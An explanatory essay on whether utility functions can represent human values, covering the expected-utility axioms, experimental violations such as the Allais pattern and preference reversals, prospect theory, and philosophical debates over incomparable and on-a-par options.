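# Can a utility function describe what people care about?

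## What does it mean to say that a utility function describes what someone cares about?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. The word "utility" comes from moral philosophers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Economists now use utility functions to model what people buy and which risks they take. Decision theorists use them to define what makes a choice rational, and many artificial intelligence researchers use them, or similar functions, to specify what a machine should aim for. Some writers go further and hold that a utility function could describe everything important to a person, perhaps even as a program that computes a score from data. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the numbers mean, and the numbers mean less than most newcomers expect.

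### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function is based on a person's comparisons between options. For any two options A and B, A ≽ B means that the person ranks A at least as high as B. Together, these comparisons form the person's preference relation. If A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, the person strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the person is indifferent between them, written A ∼ B.

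Suppose Maria would rather spend Friday evening at a concert than at dinner with a friend, and would rather have dinner than stay home. Any three numbers that decrease in that order represent her ranking, such as 3, 2 and 1, or 1000, 2 and −5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), such numbers exist for a finite set of options exactly when the person can compare every pair and their preferences are transitive, meaning that if they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C. Economists call these numbers ordinal because only their order carries information.

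To guide choices when outcomes are uncertain, a utility function has to record how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10, staying dry with an umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, then leaving the umbrella at home averages 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Taking it scores 5, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella averages 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 and taking it scores 4, so the walker should leave it.

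### Measuring the distances

Asking Maria how much more she likes the concert invites a made-up answer, so it is a poor way to measure those distances. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a better method in 1926, and *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, made it famous in 1944. Their example is a person who likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than milk. This person is offered either a cup of coffee or a glass that is equally likely to hold tea or milk. Taking the coffee, an ordinary choice, shows that the step from milk to coffee is bigger for this person than the step from coffee to tea.

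The glass is a lottery, meaning a set of outcomes that each have a stated probability. We can turn the rough test into a measurement by varying the probability. We arbitrarily assign a utility of 1 to Maria's concert and 0 to her quiet evening. Then we offer her a choice between dinner for certain and a lottery that yields the concert with probability p and the quiet evening otherwise. She takes the lottery at p = 0.95 and dinner at p = 0.3, and somewhere in between she doesn't mind which she gets. Suppose this happens at p = 0.7. Dinner then has a utility of 0.7, because that is the lottery's expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

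We can use this figure to predict choices that nobody has asked Maria about. Suppose a lottery offers a 50% chance of dinner, a 30% chance of the concert and a 20% chance of the quiet evening. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65, a little less than the 0.7 for a certain dinner, so she should prefer dinner. If she prefers the lottery, no assignment of numbers to the three evenings will make expected utility fit both this answer and her earlier one, so a utility function can fail to describe her preferences.

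Since the 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, other scales serve equally well:

| Scale | Quiet evening | Dinner | Concert | Concert ÷ dinner | Step from home to dinner ÷ step from dinner to concert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.43 | 2.33 |
| 0 to 100 | 0 | 70 | 100 | 1.43 | 2.33 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 170 | 200 | 1.18 | 2.33 |

Maria's preferences don't determine how many times as much she values the concert as dinner. The ratio is 1.43 on the scale from 0 to 100, but it changes when the zero point moves, as the last row shows, even though all three rows describe the same preferences. Only the ratios between differences in utility stay the same. In symbols, if u represents someone's preferences over lotteries, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this with temperature. When people could judge only that one body was warmer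 than another, any numbers that increased with warmth would have served. Thermometers later left only the zero and the unit to choose.

For the same reason, the numbers can't be used to compare how strongly different people feel. Maria's brother might also put dinner at 0.7 between the same two evenings. He and Maria would give the same answers about lotteries even if the evenings ranged from misery to bliss for him and only from dull to pleasant for her.

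### The theorem and its four axioms

So far we have assumed that Maria judges lotteries by their expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem replaces that assumption with four conditions on her preferences, called axioms. Below, A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries, and pA + (1−p)C is the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

*Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.* For every pair of options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that being as happy with an apple as with a banana differs from having no view. For a harder comparison, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory asks whether anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves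 called completeness a hypothesis, and thought it might be more realistic to allow for pairs that a person cannot rank.

Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. For example, someone who prefers a car to a boat and a boat to a bicycle should prefer the car to the bicycle (Li, 2025, *From Axioms to Algorithms*).

*Independence: for any C and any p above 0 and below 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.* Suppose a person prefers an apple to a banana and must choose between two coins that are equally likely to land heads. With the first coin, they get an apple on heads and chocolate on tails. With the second, they get a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The chance of chocolate is the same either way, so they should pick the first coin. Critics attack this axiom most, partly because people violate it in well-known experiments.

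*Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p from 0 to 1, pA + (1−p)C ∼ B.* Maria's break-even chance of 0.7 is an example of such a p. The axiom rules out any outcome so bad that someone would refuse even a tiny chance of it in exchange for a modest gain. Many people say that death is such an outcome and that they would not risk it for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

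Now take a finite set of outcomes x₁, x₂, … and all the lotteries over them. The theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that, for any lottery L with probabilities pᵢ and any lottery M with probabilities qᵢ,

L ≽ M exactly when Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ u(xᵢ).

The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

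Maria's case shows roughly why the axioms are enough. Suppose the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. By continuity, the person values each outcome in between the same as some lottery over those two, and that lottery's chance of the best outcome becomes the outcome's utility. By independence, replacing each prize in a larger lottery with its matching lottery doesn't change how much the person values the whole. In the 50–30–20 lottery above, we can replace dinner with a 70% chance of the concert and a 30% chance of the quiet evening. This gives a 65% chance of the concert (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3) and a 35% chance of the quiet evening overall. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, which is its expected utility, and the person prefers the lottery with the larger chance. This also assumes that the person cares only about the overall odds,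 and takes no pleasure or displeasure in a gamble that comes in two stages.

Li wrote out the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the proof is very unlikely to contain an error. People still disagree about whether anyone's preferences meet the four conditions, and whether they should.

### What the numbers stand for

The numbers a utility function assigns do not stand for money. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. He argued that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it but a poor man could not, although the ticket offers both men the same sums at the same odds.

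The numbers also don't stand for pleasure in current usage, though they once did. For Jeremy Bentham, and later John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, an outcome with more utility was one that brought more pleasure or happiness. The economist John Harsanyi called this "happiness theory". In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he recounts how later economists moved to "preference theory", in which the utility function is only a convenient summary of what a person prefers. Dinner gets a higher number than a night at home because Maria prefers it, not the other way round. Harsanyi adds that economists could restate their whole theory without mentioning utility, though this would be somewhat inconvenient.

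His main objection to happiness theory is that people want more than pleasant states of mind. They want real success and love, and would not settle for a perfect illusion of them. They also want things for other people. Parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's sake rather than for their own pleasure.

A utility function can describe such parents, because none of the four axioms refers to the person's own interests. If Maria would rather her friend had the last concert ticket, then "my friend goes" gets a higher number than "I go", and the theorem applies as before. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* count bodily cravings, moral commitments, love and terror among the motives that utility has to cover. The common complaint that utility maximisers must be selfish therefore rests on the older meaning of "utility". The economist Amartya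 Sen raised a more careful objection in 1977, suggesting that one ranking is too few and that a person's psychology needs separate rankings for narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitments. The lecture notes reply that a person facing a decision has to make a single choice, so the motives must somehow combine into one overall ranking. That is a fair point about choosing, but it leaves open how well the combined ranking reflects what the person values.

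Maria also doesn't need to have any of these numbers in her head. The theorem shows only that she chooses *as if* she were maximising expected utility. According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory*, an agent need not see herself as a maximiser or even have the concept of expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern granted that ordinary people conduct their economic lives in "considerable haziness", but argued that people were just as hazy about heat and light before physicists measured them.

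The word "prefers" is still ambiguous. Many economists use it for what a person chooses or would choose. Completeness is then almost guaranteed, since a person who must choose will end up with something. Most philosophers use it for a judgement that one option is better, which makes completeness a demanding assumption. Even these judgements can fail to reflect what a person cares about. Harsanyi describes a man with pneumonia, Ron, who asks for medicine B because he falsely believes it works better than A. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the medical facts, is for A. A utility function could summarise either preference, but a doctor who wanted to help Ron would need the informed one.

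### What the function takes as input

A utility function also needs a domain, the set of things it assigns numbers to. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which the domain determines whether any utility function fits a person's choices. Emily is undecided between a red mug and a blue one and picks the red more or less at random. Someone then offers her £1 to swap, and she refuses. If the domain contains only mugs and money, no utility function fits her, because she found the mugs equally good but refused £1 to swap them. If it also contains events such as "giving up a mug that is already mine", her choices are consistent. Economists often take bundles of goods as the domain, whereas philosophers tend to prefer possible states of the world. Bowling and colleagues use histories, the full sequences of an agent's observations and actions. A function over the data a person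 receives and a function over the world that produces that data can also assign different utilities to the same event.

### Three different claims

People who say that a utility function describes what someone cares about may be claiming any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Some claim that people's preferences actually fit a utility function, and much of economics uses this as a working assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility explains that economists may mean it as a description of how people decide, or only as a way to predict their choices correctly, whatever goes on in their minds. Experiments can count against either version.

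Many decision theorists claim instead that a rational person's preferences *must* fit a utility function. Experiments on choice cannot settle this, since people may sometimes be irrational. Support for the claim comes from theorems like the one above, which *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* ranks as the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility. The argument depends on whether rationality requires each axiom. If it does, it also requires preferences that fit a utility function.

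The remaining claim is that designers of machines should write the machines' goals in this form. Its best-known basis is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of rewards, the numbers an agent receives at each step. Taken literally, the hypothesis is about what goals are, and the advice to designers follows only for those who accept it.

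The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates several claims made in AI safety, among them that advanced AI will behave as if it maximised a utility function, that such functions are a useful model of human preferences, and that a person's values would settle into one after enough reflection. Its author notes that researchers tend to accept or reject these claims together, though the arguments connecting them are thin. One commenter on the post concedes that human preferences are inconsistent, but argues that no machine could fully satisfy inconsistent preferences anyway, so giving it a utility function that approximates them may lose little. That argument relies on the view that rational preferences must fit a utility function, and it can succeed even if no actual person's preferences do.

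## Do people's actual choices fit a utility function?

The claim that people's preferences fit a utility function is the easiest of the three to test. If Maria judges lotteries by their expected utility, her answers to some questions determine her answers to others, so an experimenter can ask both and check whether the answers are consistent. Many people's answers are not. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) reported general agreement that expected utility theory does not describe individual choice adequately. Researchers still disagree about why, and some of their explanations would mean that people have a utility function despite giving inconsistent answers.

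### The Allais pattern

The French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous test in 1953. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a milder version in 1979, with prizes in Israeli pounds at a time when a typical Israeli family had a net income of about 3,000 a month. They asked 72 people to imagine two choices:

| Problem | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
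| 1 | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| 2 | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 83% |
| 2 | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 17% |

No utility function fits the popular answer to both problems. Since the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, let u(0) = 0. Taking the certain 2,400 in Problem 1 then means

u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400).

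Subtracting 0.66 u(2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500). But choosing the chance of 2,500 in Problem 2 means 0.33 u(2,500) > 0.34 u(2,400), which is the opposite.

These answers violate independence. Both options in Problem 1 include a 66% chance of 2,400, and replacing that with a 66% chance of nothing gives Problem 2. Because the change is the same for both options, by independence it shouldn't affect which one a person prefers. This reasoning holds only if "nothing" is the same outcome in both problems, which someone who would regret giving up a certain 2,400 in Problem 1 could deny.

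People who handle risk for a living give the same answers. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers two problems, each a choice between imaginary bets on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index, with prizes of $25,000 and $75,000. The problems again differed only in a part that both options shared. In the first, 68% preferred a certain $25,000, and in the second, 77% preferred the bet that could pay $75,000. Fifty-three percent made both of these choices, which together violate independence.

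### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation, prospect theory, changes both halves of the expected utility formula. Its value function scores gains and losses from a reference point, usually the person's current situation, where economists would normally score the person's final wealth. Its weighting function turns probabilities into decision weights. In the 1992 version the two functions are

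v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and v(x) = −2.25 (−x)^0.88 for losses,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

The exponent of 0.88 and the loss multiplier of 2.25 are median estimates from 25 graduate students, who each spent three hours choosing between lotteries and certain sums. Because the exponent is below 1, a second $100 adds less value than the first. The multiplier makes a loss count 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The students typically wanted a prize of about $202 to accept a coin flip that could cost them $100.

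These functions produce the Allais pattern. In a lottery with only gains, the best prize gets the weight w(p), where p is its probability. The next prize's weight is the increase in w when its probability is added to p. In Problem 1, w(0.33) is about 0.334 and w(0.99) is about 0.912, so the 2,500 gets a weight of 0.334 and the 2,400 gets 0.912 − 0.334 = 0.578. If we count the value of 2,400 as 1, then 2,500 is worth 1.037, and the lottery is worth 0.334 × 1.037 + 0.578 = 0.924, less than the certain 2,400. In Problem 2, the 33% chance of 2,500 is worth 0.334 × 1.037 = 0.346, more than the 0.339 for the 34% chance of 2,400. The preference switches because going from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to the weight, while going from 33% to 34% adds only 0.005.

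The same curve accounts for what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. Their students typically valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, well above its average payoff of $5, but a 95% chance at only $78. Their attitudes reversed for losses. A 5% chance of losing $100 seemed as bad as a certain loss of $8, and a 95% chance only as bad as a certain loss of $84. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four attitudes.

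Prospect theory still gives every lottery a number, so someone who follows it can compare any two lotteries and ranks them transitively, as long as the reference point stays fixed. The Allais pattern shows that people don't score outcomes and then average the scores by probability, but they could still score lotteries by some other rule, such as prospect theory's.

The reference point is a more serious problem for a utility function. *Prospect Theory*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives an example from Kahneman. Anthony has $1 million and Betty has $4 million. Each can either end up with $2 million for certain or take an equal chance of $1 million or $4 million. If they share a utility function over wealth, they should make the same choice, because the final outcomes are identical. Prospect theory predicts that Anthony will take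 the $2 million, which is a gain for him, and that Betty will gamble, because she would count $2 million as a loss. A single function of final wealth alone can't describe both of them, or one person who starts with Anthony's wealth and later has Betty's.

These results have held up better than many in psychology. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the 20 original problems from 1979 to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of the problems and for 12 of the 13 contrasts (comparisons between two problems, like the pair above), but the effects were usually weaker than in 1979. The failed contrast tested whether people who avoid risk with gains seek it with losses, and participants split almost evenly on those two problems.

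Across the contrasts, 44% of choices fitted expected utility, another 47% fitted only prospect theory, and 9% fitted neither. Prospect theory's total of 91% somewhat overstates its success. A pair of problems like Allais's allows four pairs of answers, of which two fit expected utility and three fit prospect theory, so random answers would fit the theories 50% and 75% of the time. Comparing the 47% that departed from expected utility in the direction prospect theory predicts with the 9% that departed in the other direction is more informative.

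### When the price contradicts the choice

People who show the Allais pattern could still have a stable ranking of lotteries, just not an expected utility ranking. Preference reversals are evidence against even that. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets that had nearly the same average payoff. One was a safe bet, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants chose the bet they would rather play from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. A person with a single ranking should put the higher price on the bet they chose.

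| Participants | Price asked for | Stakes | Chose the safe bet: share who priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot: share who priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students | Lowest selling price | Real money | 56% | 11% |

These shares pool the choices of all participants. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet. The students rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they didn't, so they weren't choosing at random between bets that seemed equally good. In the third experiment, the students saw each pair three times and were reminded of their earlier answers before the last, but they still reversed more than half of their choices of the safe bet.

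The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that the finding had no bearing on economics. They tested several ways to explain it away, including a lack of incentives and confusion about selling prices, but the reversals persisted. When students chose the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time with no money at stake, and 70% of the time when they played for money.

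Taken literally, a reversal violates transitivity. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet to the long shot, but values the safe bet the same as $4 and the long shot the same as $6. Since they prefer $6 to $4, transitivity requires them to prefer the long shot to the safe bet, which contradicts their choice.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the mismatch between prices and choices by how people arrive at each. To name a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this account. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this had almost no effect on which bet they chose (−0.03). The possible losses did affect choices,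 but made no such difference to prices. People chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger loss, and 34% when the safe bet did.

Psychologists call such preferences constructed, meaning that people work them out in response to a question, and the form of the question affects the result. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, which are more basic. The experiments support only a narrower conclusion, that the form of the question can change a preference when the options are close. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately matched the options' average payoffs so that small differences in method could change which one people preferred, and nothing in their results suggests that people would reverse a preference for $100 over $5. In close cases, though, a person may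 choose one option but put a higher price on the other, and a utility function can match at most one of those rankings.

### Do people prefer in circles?

Direct tests of transitivity have been more favourable to the theory, though Tversky found violations in 1969. He showed students five lotteries whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. He drew the chances as slices of a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring lotteries looked nearly equally likely to win, and he expected people to pick the larger prize. The difference in odds between the first and last lotteries was obvious, so there he expected them to pick the better odds, which would make their preferences circular. From 18 students he selected eight who seemed inclined to choose this way, and each compared every pair 20 times. Most of the eight had circular preferences,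 judged by which lottery they chose more often in each pair.

A person's most frequent choices between pairs of options can form a cycle even when her preferences on any given day do not. Suppose Maria ranks three lotteries A, B, C from best to worst on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but over many days she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time.

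Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober developed this objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). If someone always has some transitive ranking, the share of times they choose A over B, plus the share for B over C, minus the share for A over C, can't exceed 1. Maria just meets this condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If she chose A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each, she would break it, since 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. The three researchers reanalysed Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies and found that much of the evidence for intransitive preferences was compatible with transitive ones. But preferences can be transitive in this sense without one utility function per person, since Maria in this example has three and which one applies depends on the day.

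### Noise, effort and artificial gambles

People are inconsistent from one occasion to the next. When Tversky and Kahneman's students valued the same lotteries again in a later session, the correlation between their two answers averaged only 0.55. Such noise can explain many apparent failures of transitivity, but not the Allais pattern. If everyone had a utility function and picked the wrong option by mistake less than half of the time, whichever answer most people truly preferred in Problem 1 would also win in Problem 2, and the majority would not switch sides as it did. Noise alone can't explain preference reversals either, because they run mostly in one direction. Collins and James (2015) attribute them to noisy choice combined with the difference between pricing and choosing.

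Some psychologists build the noise into the process of deciding. The forum post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* describes one such model, decision field theory. A person's attention moves between the possible consequences, each option gains or loses support as it does, and the person chooses when one option's support crosses a threshold. Important decisions have a higher threshold, so the person deliberates longer and the options' initial support has less influence. The model explains why someone in a hurry tends to stick with the status quo, which a plain utility function doesn't. One commenter replies that simple models of people pursuing their goals still predict a good deal, for example that people buy less of something when its price rises. The post's author accepts that such models are useful in certain situations. But describing everything a person cares about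 requires a much closer fit than predicting markets, which needs only a rough one.

Another reply, known as resource rationality, is that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. A shortcut that sometimes goes wrong can still be the best policy once the effort of thinking is counted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour this as a shared explanation for many biases. It fits the choices in Tversky's lotteries well, since ignoring a barely visible difference in odds saves effort and rarely loses much money. It also fits preference reversals, because starting from the prize and adjusting is a quick way to find a price. The Allais pattern is harder to explain this way, because the problems are short and someone saving effort could simply compare average payoffs, which would lead them to choose the 2,500 option both times. Where the explanation works, people may still have a utility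 function that their choices reveal imperfectly.

If saving effort were the main cause, larger stakes should also remove most of the violations. Tversky and Kahneman describe a test of this by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata, who paid students in Beijing up to about three times their normal monthly income for a single session. Even at those stakes, the students priced a 5% chance of winning at around three times its average payoff. Practice seems to reduce violations more than money does. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) studied repetition, feedback and incentives, both inside and outside markets, and made reversals less common.

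The Beijing result also bears on the complaint that laboratory gambles are unlike real decisions, as does Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, which repeated their experiment in a Las Vegas casino. The gamblers reversed their preferences much as the students had, with losing bets as well as winning ones. The complaint is stronger for decisions such as whom to marry or whether to move abroad, where nobody knows the probabilities and there are few chances to practise. People may well take more care over these than over a bet. But experimenters can't set the probabilities in such decisions, so nobody has shown that these fit a utility function either.

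## Can everything a person values be ranked on one scale?

Someone deciding whom to marry or which career to follow can find that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good either, even when she knows both options well and the probabilities involved. Her preferences then violate completeness, so no single utility function can represent them.

### A small rise in pay

Suppose Maria could become a lawyer or a clarinettist, a choice that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described in 1986. She knows both professions well, and neither career seems better to her. If the law firm adds $1,000 a year to its offer, the legal career improves, yet she is as undecided as before. This suggests that she isn't indifferent between the careers, because someone indifferent between two identical cans of cola would take whichever became a penny cheaper.

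Her reaction shows that she isn't indifferent between law and music. If u(law) = u(music), and u(law with the raise) > u(law), then u(law with the raise) > u(music), so the raise should have made her prefer law. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) calls this the small-improvement argument in *The Possibility of Parity*.

She also gives a version that doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to a particular raise. In it, a lawyer's salary starts so low that music is the better career, then rises a dollar at a time until law is better. If the careers were exactly equal at some salary along the way, fifty cents less would make law worse than music and fifty cents more would make it better. It is hard to believe that one dollar could reverse the ranking of two such different lives.

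### Four explanations

Maria may not know which career she should prefer. Such different lives are hard to compare, so we would expect her to be unsure even if there were an answer, and a small raise wouldn't make her sure. Someone who can't tell which of two distant mountains is higher still can't tell after one of them grows by a metre. On this view, Maria has a complete ranking, and the small-improvement argument shows only that she doesn't know all of it.

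Chang replies with an example about drinks. You taste a pungent coffee and a soothing jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first, but still not better than the coffee. You have all the relevant information, and nobody is better placed to judge what tastes better to you. A sceptic can accept this about drinks and still insist that people are ignorant about careers, because they can be wrong about how a life would go. Preference reversals also give some reason to distrust fine judgements about close options. But a utility function is supposed to describe Maria's preferences, and she is a better authority on those than on which career would make her happier.

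Raz says the careers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they aren't equal, and there is nothing more to find out. This takes Maria's reaction at face value and fits the thought that law and music offer different goods with no common unit. But Maria would not hesitate to choose a good legal career over life as a clarinettist who can barely play a scale. Those careers also differ in kind, so a difference in kind can't be enough to prevent comparison. Raz can limit his claim to careers where neither is far better than the other, but then he needs to explain why only those are incomparable.

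Incomparability also faces an objection from language. In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) argue that every comparative expression in natural language, including "better", ranks any two things to which it applies. They say we need this principle to explain why certain inferences are obviously valid. One of their arguments assumes that if one thing is good and another isn't, the good one is better. On that assumption, two incomparable careers would have to be either both good or both not good, whatever the standard for a good career. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reject the arguments built on this assumption and defend incomparability.

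Chang thinks Maria's careers are comparable, but that neither is better and they aren't equal. They stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Her main argument starts with Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one, Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. Chang holds that one small change in a single respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If this holds at each step back up the series, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

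*Parity and Comparability* objects that this principle about small changes may beg the question, and Chang herself allows exceptions. Suppose we can't weigh one person's well-being against another's, so that an outcome is better only if somebody gains and nobody loses. If two people have well-being of (10, 9) in one outcome and (9, 10) in another, the outcomes are incomparable. Raising the 9 in the second outcome to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9), so a small change makes an incomparable pair comparable. Chang answers that her principle applies only where considerations can be balanced against each other. But someone who agrees with Raz will deny that the merits of law and music can always be balanced, so the argument is unlikely to persuade them.

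The remaining explanation is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. John Broome defends this view in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022). A vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, and a claim using the word is definitely true if it is true on all of them. If law paid $20,000, a career in music might be better on every precise meaning, and if law paid $500,000, law might be. At salaries in between, the precise meanings disagree, so neither career is definitely better.

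Broome argues that it is vague which career is better, not that the two are incomparable, because the case for law seems to get gradually stronger as the salary rises. Vagueness explains this, since law is better than music on more and more of the precise meanings of "better". If the careers were incomparable over some range of salaries, law would have the same standing against music throughout that range. Broome admits that this argument is not conclusive. He also used to rely on a "collapsing principle": if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for his holidays and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than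 Ireland for Elson, which would be true only if France were definitely large.

Chang objects to explaining hard comparisons as cases of vagueness, because we can settle borderline cases arbitrarily. If Herbert is borderline bald and Jack has to classify him as bald or not bald, Jack can toss a coin. If Jill classifies Herbert the other way, she and Jack have nothing to argue about. But a coin toss can't settle whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, and people who disagree about that can give each other reasons. Maria might toss a coin to choose a career, but she wouldn't think the result showed which one was better. This seems to me a real difference, though a defender of the vagueness view could reply that value words are vague in a special way that leaves room for argument. Chang answers that nobody has yet explained what that kind of vagueness would be.

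### Several utility functions instead of one

These explanations have different consequences for the mathematics. If Maria is only ignorant, one utility function describes her and she doesn't know all of its values. Otherwise we need something like the following, where the two functions weigh pay and music differently:

| Career | Function 1 | Function 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 | 4 | 5 |
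| Law with the raise | 6.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Music | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If Maria prefers one option to another only when both functions give it the higher number, she prefers law with the raise to law without it, but has no preference between music and either legal career. No single utility function can represent these preferences. The average of the two functions, for example, puts law with the raise above music, a preference Maria doesn't have.

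In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed that even without completeness, under suitable conditions, some expected utility function gives a higher number to A than to B whenever a person strictly prefers A to B. But a higher number no longer implies a preference, as the average column shows. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that if preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, a set of utility functions can represent them exactly. The person ranks A at least as high as B if and only if every function in the set gives A at least as much expected utility.

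Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention utilities that are intervals instead of single numbers. Intervals are simpler but can lose information. For example, law would get the interval from 4 to 6, and law with the raise would get 4.1 to 6.1. If one option beats another only when its whole interval lies higher, Maria would no longer prefer law with the raise to law without it, because the intervals overlap.

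A set of functions suits the vagueness view well. Each function stands for one precise meaning of "better", and the person definitely prefers an option when every function ranks it higher. A set also suits incomparability, though on that view there is no complete ranking for any of the functions to capture. It is less adequate for Chang's view, because the table shows only that neither career is better, not whether they are incomparable or on a par. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz distinguishes these two relations by asking which preferences are reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that he counts two options as on a par when a person may reasonably prefer either one. Because he also considers when it is reasonable to have no preference at all, his scheme allows 15 relations between two options.

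A set of functions still gives some guidance about what to choose. Maria can't always pick the option with the highest number, because that option may differ from one function to another. Amartya Sen's rule, which Andersson and Herlitz discuss, is to choose any option as long as no other available option is better. If all three careers are on offer, Maria may choose music or law with the raise, but not law without it. Whether such gaps in a ranking are rational depends partly on whether someone could exploit a person who chooses this way.

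### When one value always comes first

A person may also be able to rank every pair of options and still have no utility function. Suppose Maria always prefers the option with the lower risk of death and considers enjoyment only if the risks are equal. Economists call this a lexicographic order because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

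Such preferences violate continuity, because no gamble between a concert and death is exactly as good to Maria as a guaranteed dinner. She prefers the dinner if the gamble carries any chance of death, and the concert if it carries none.

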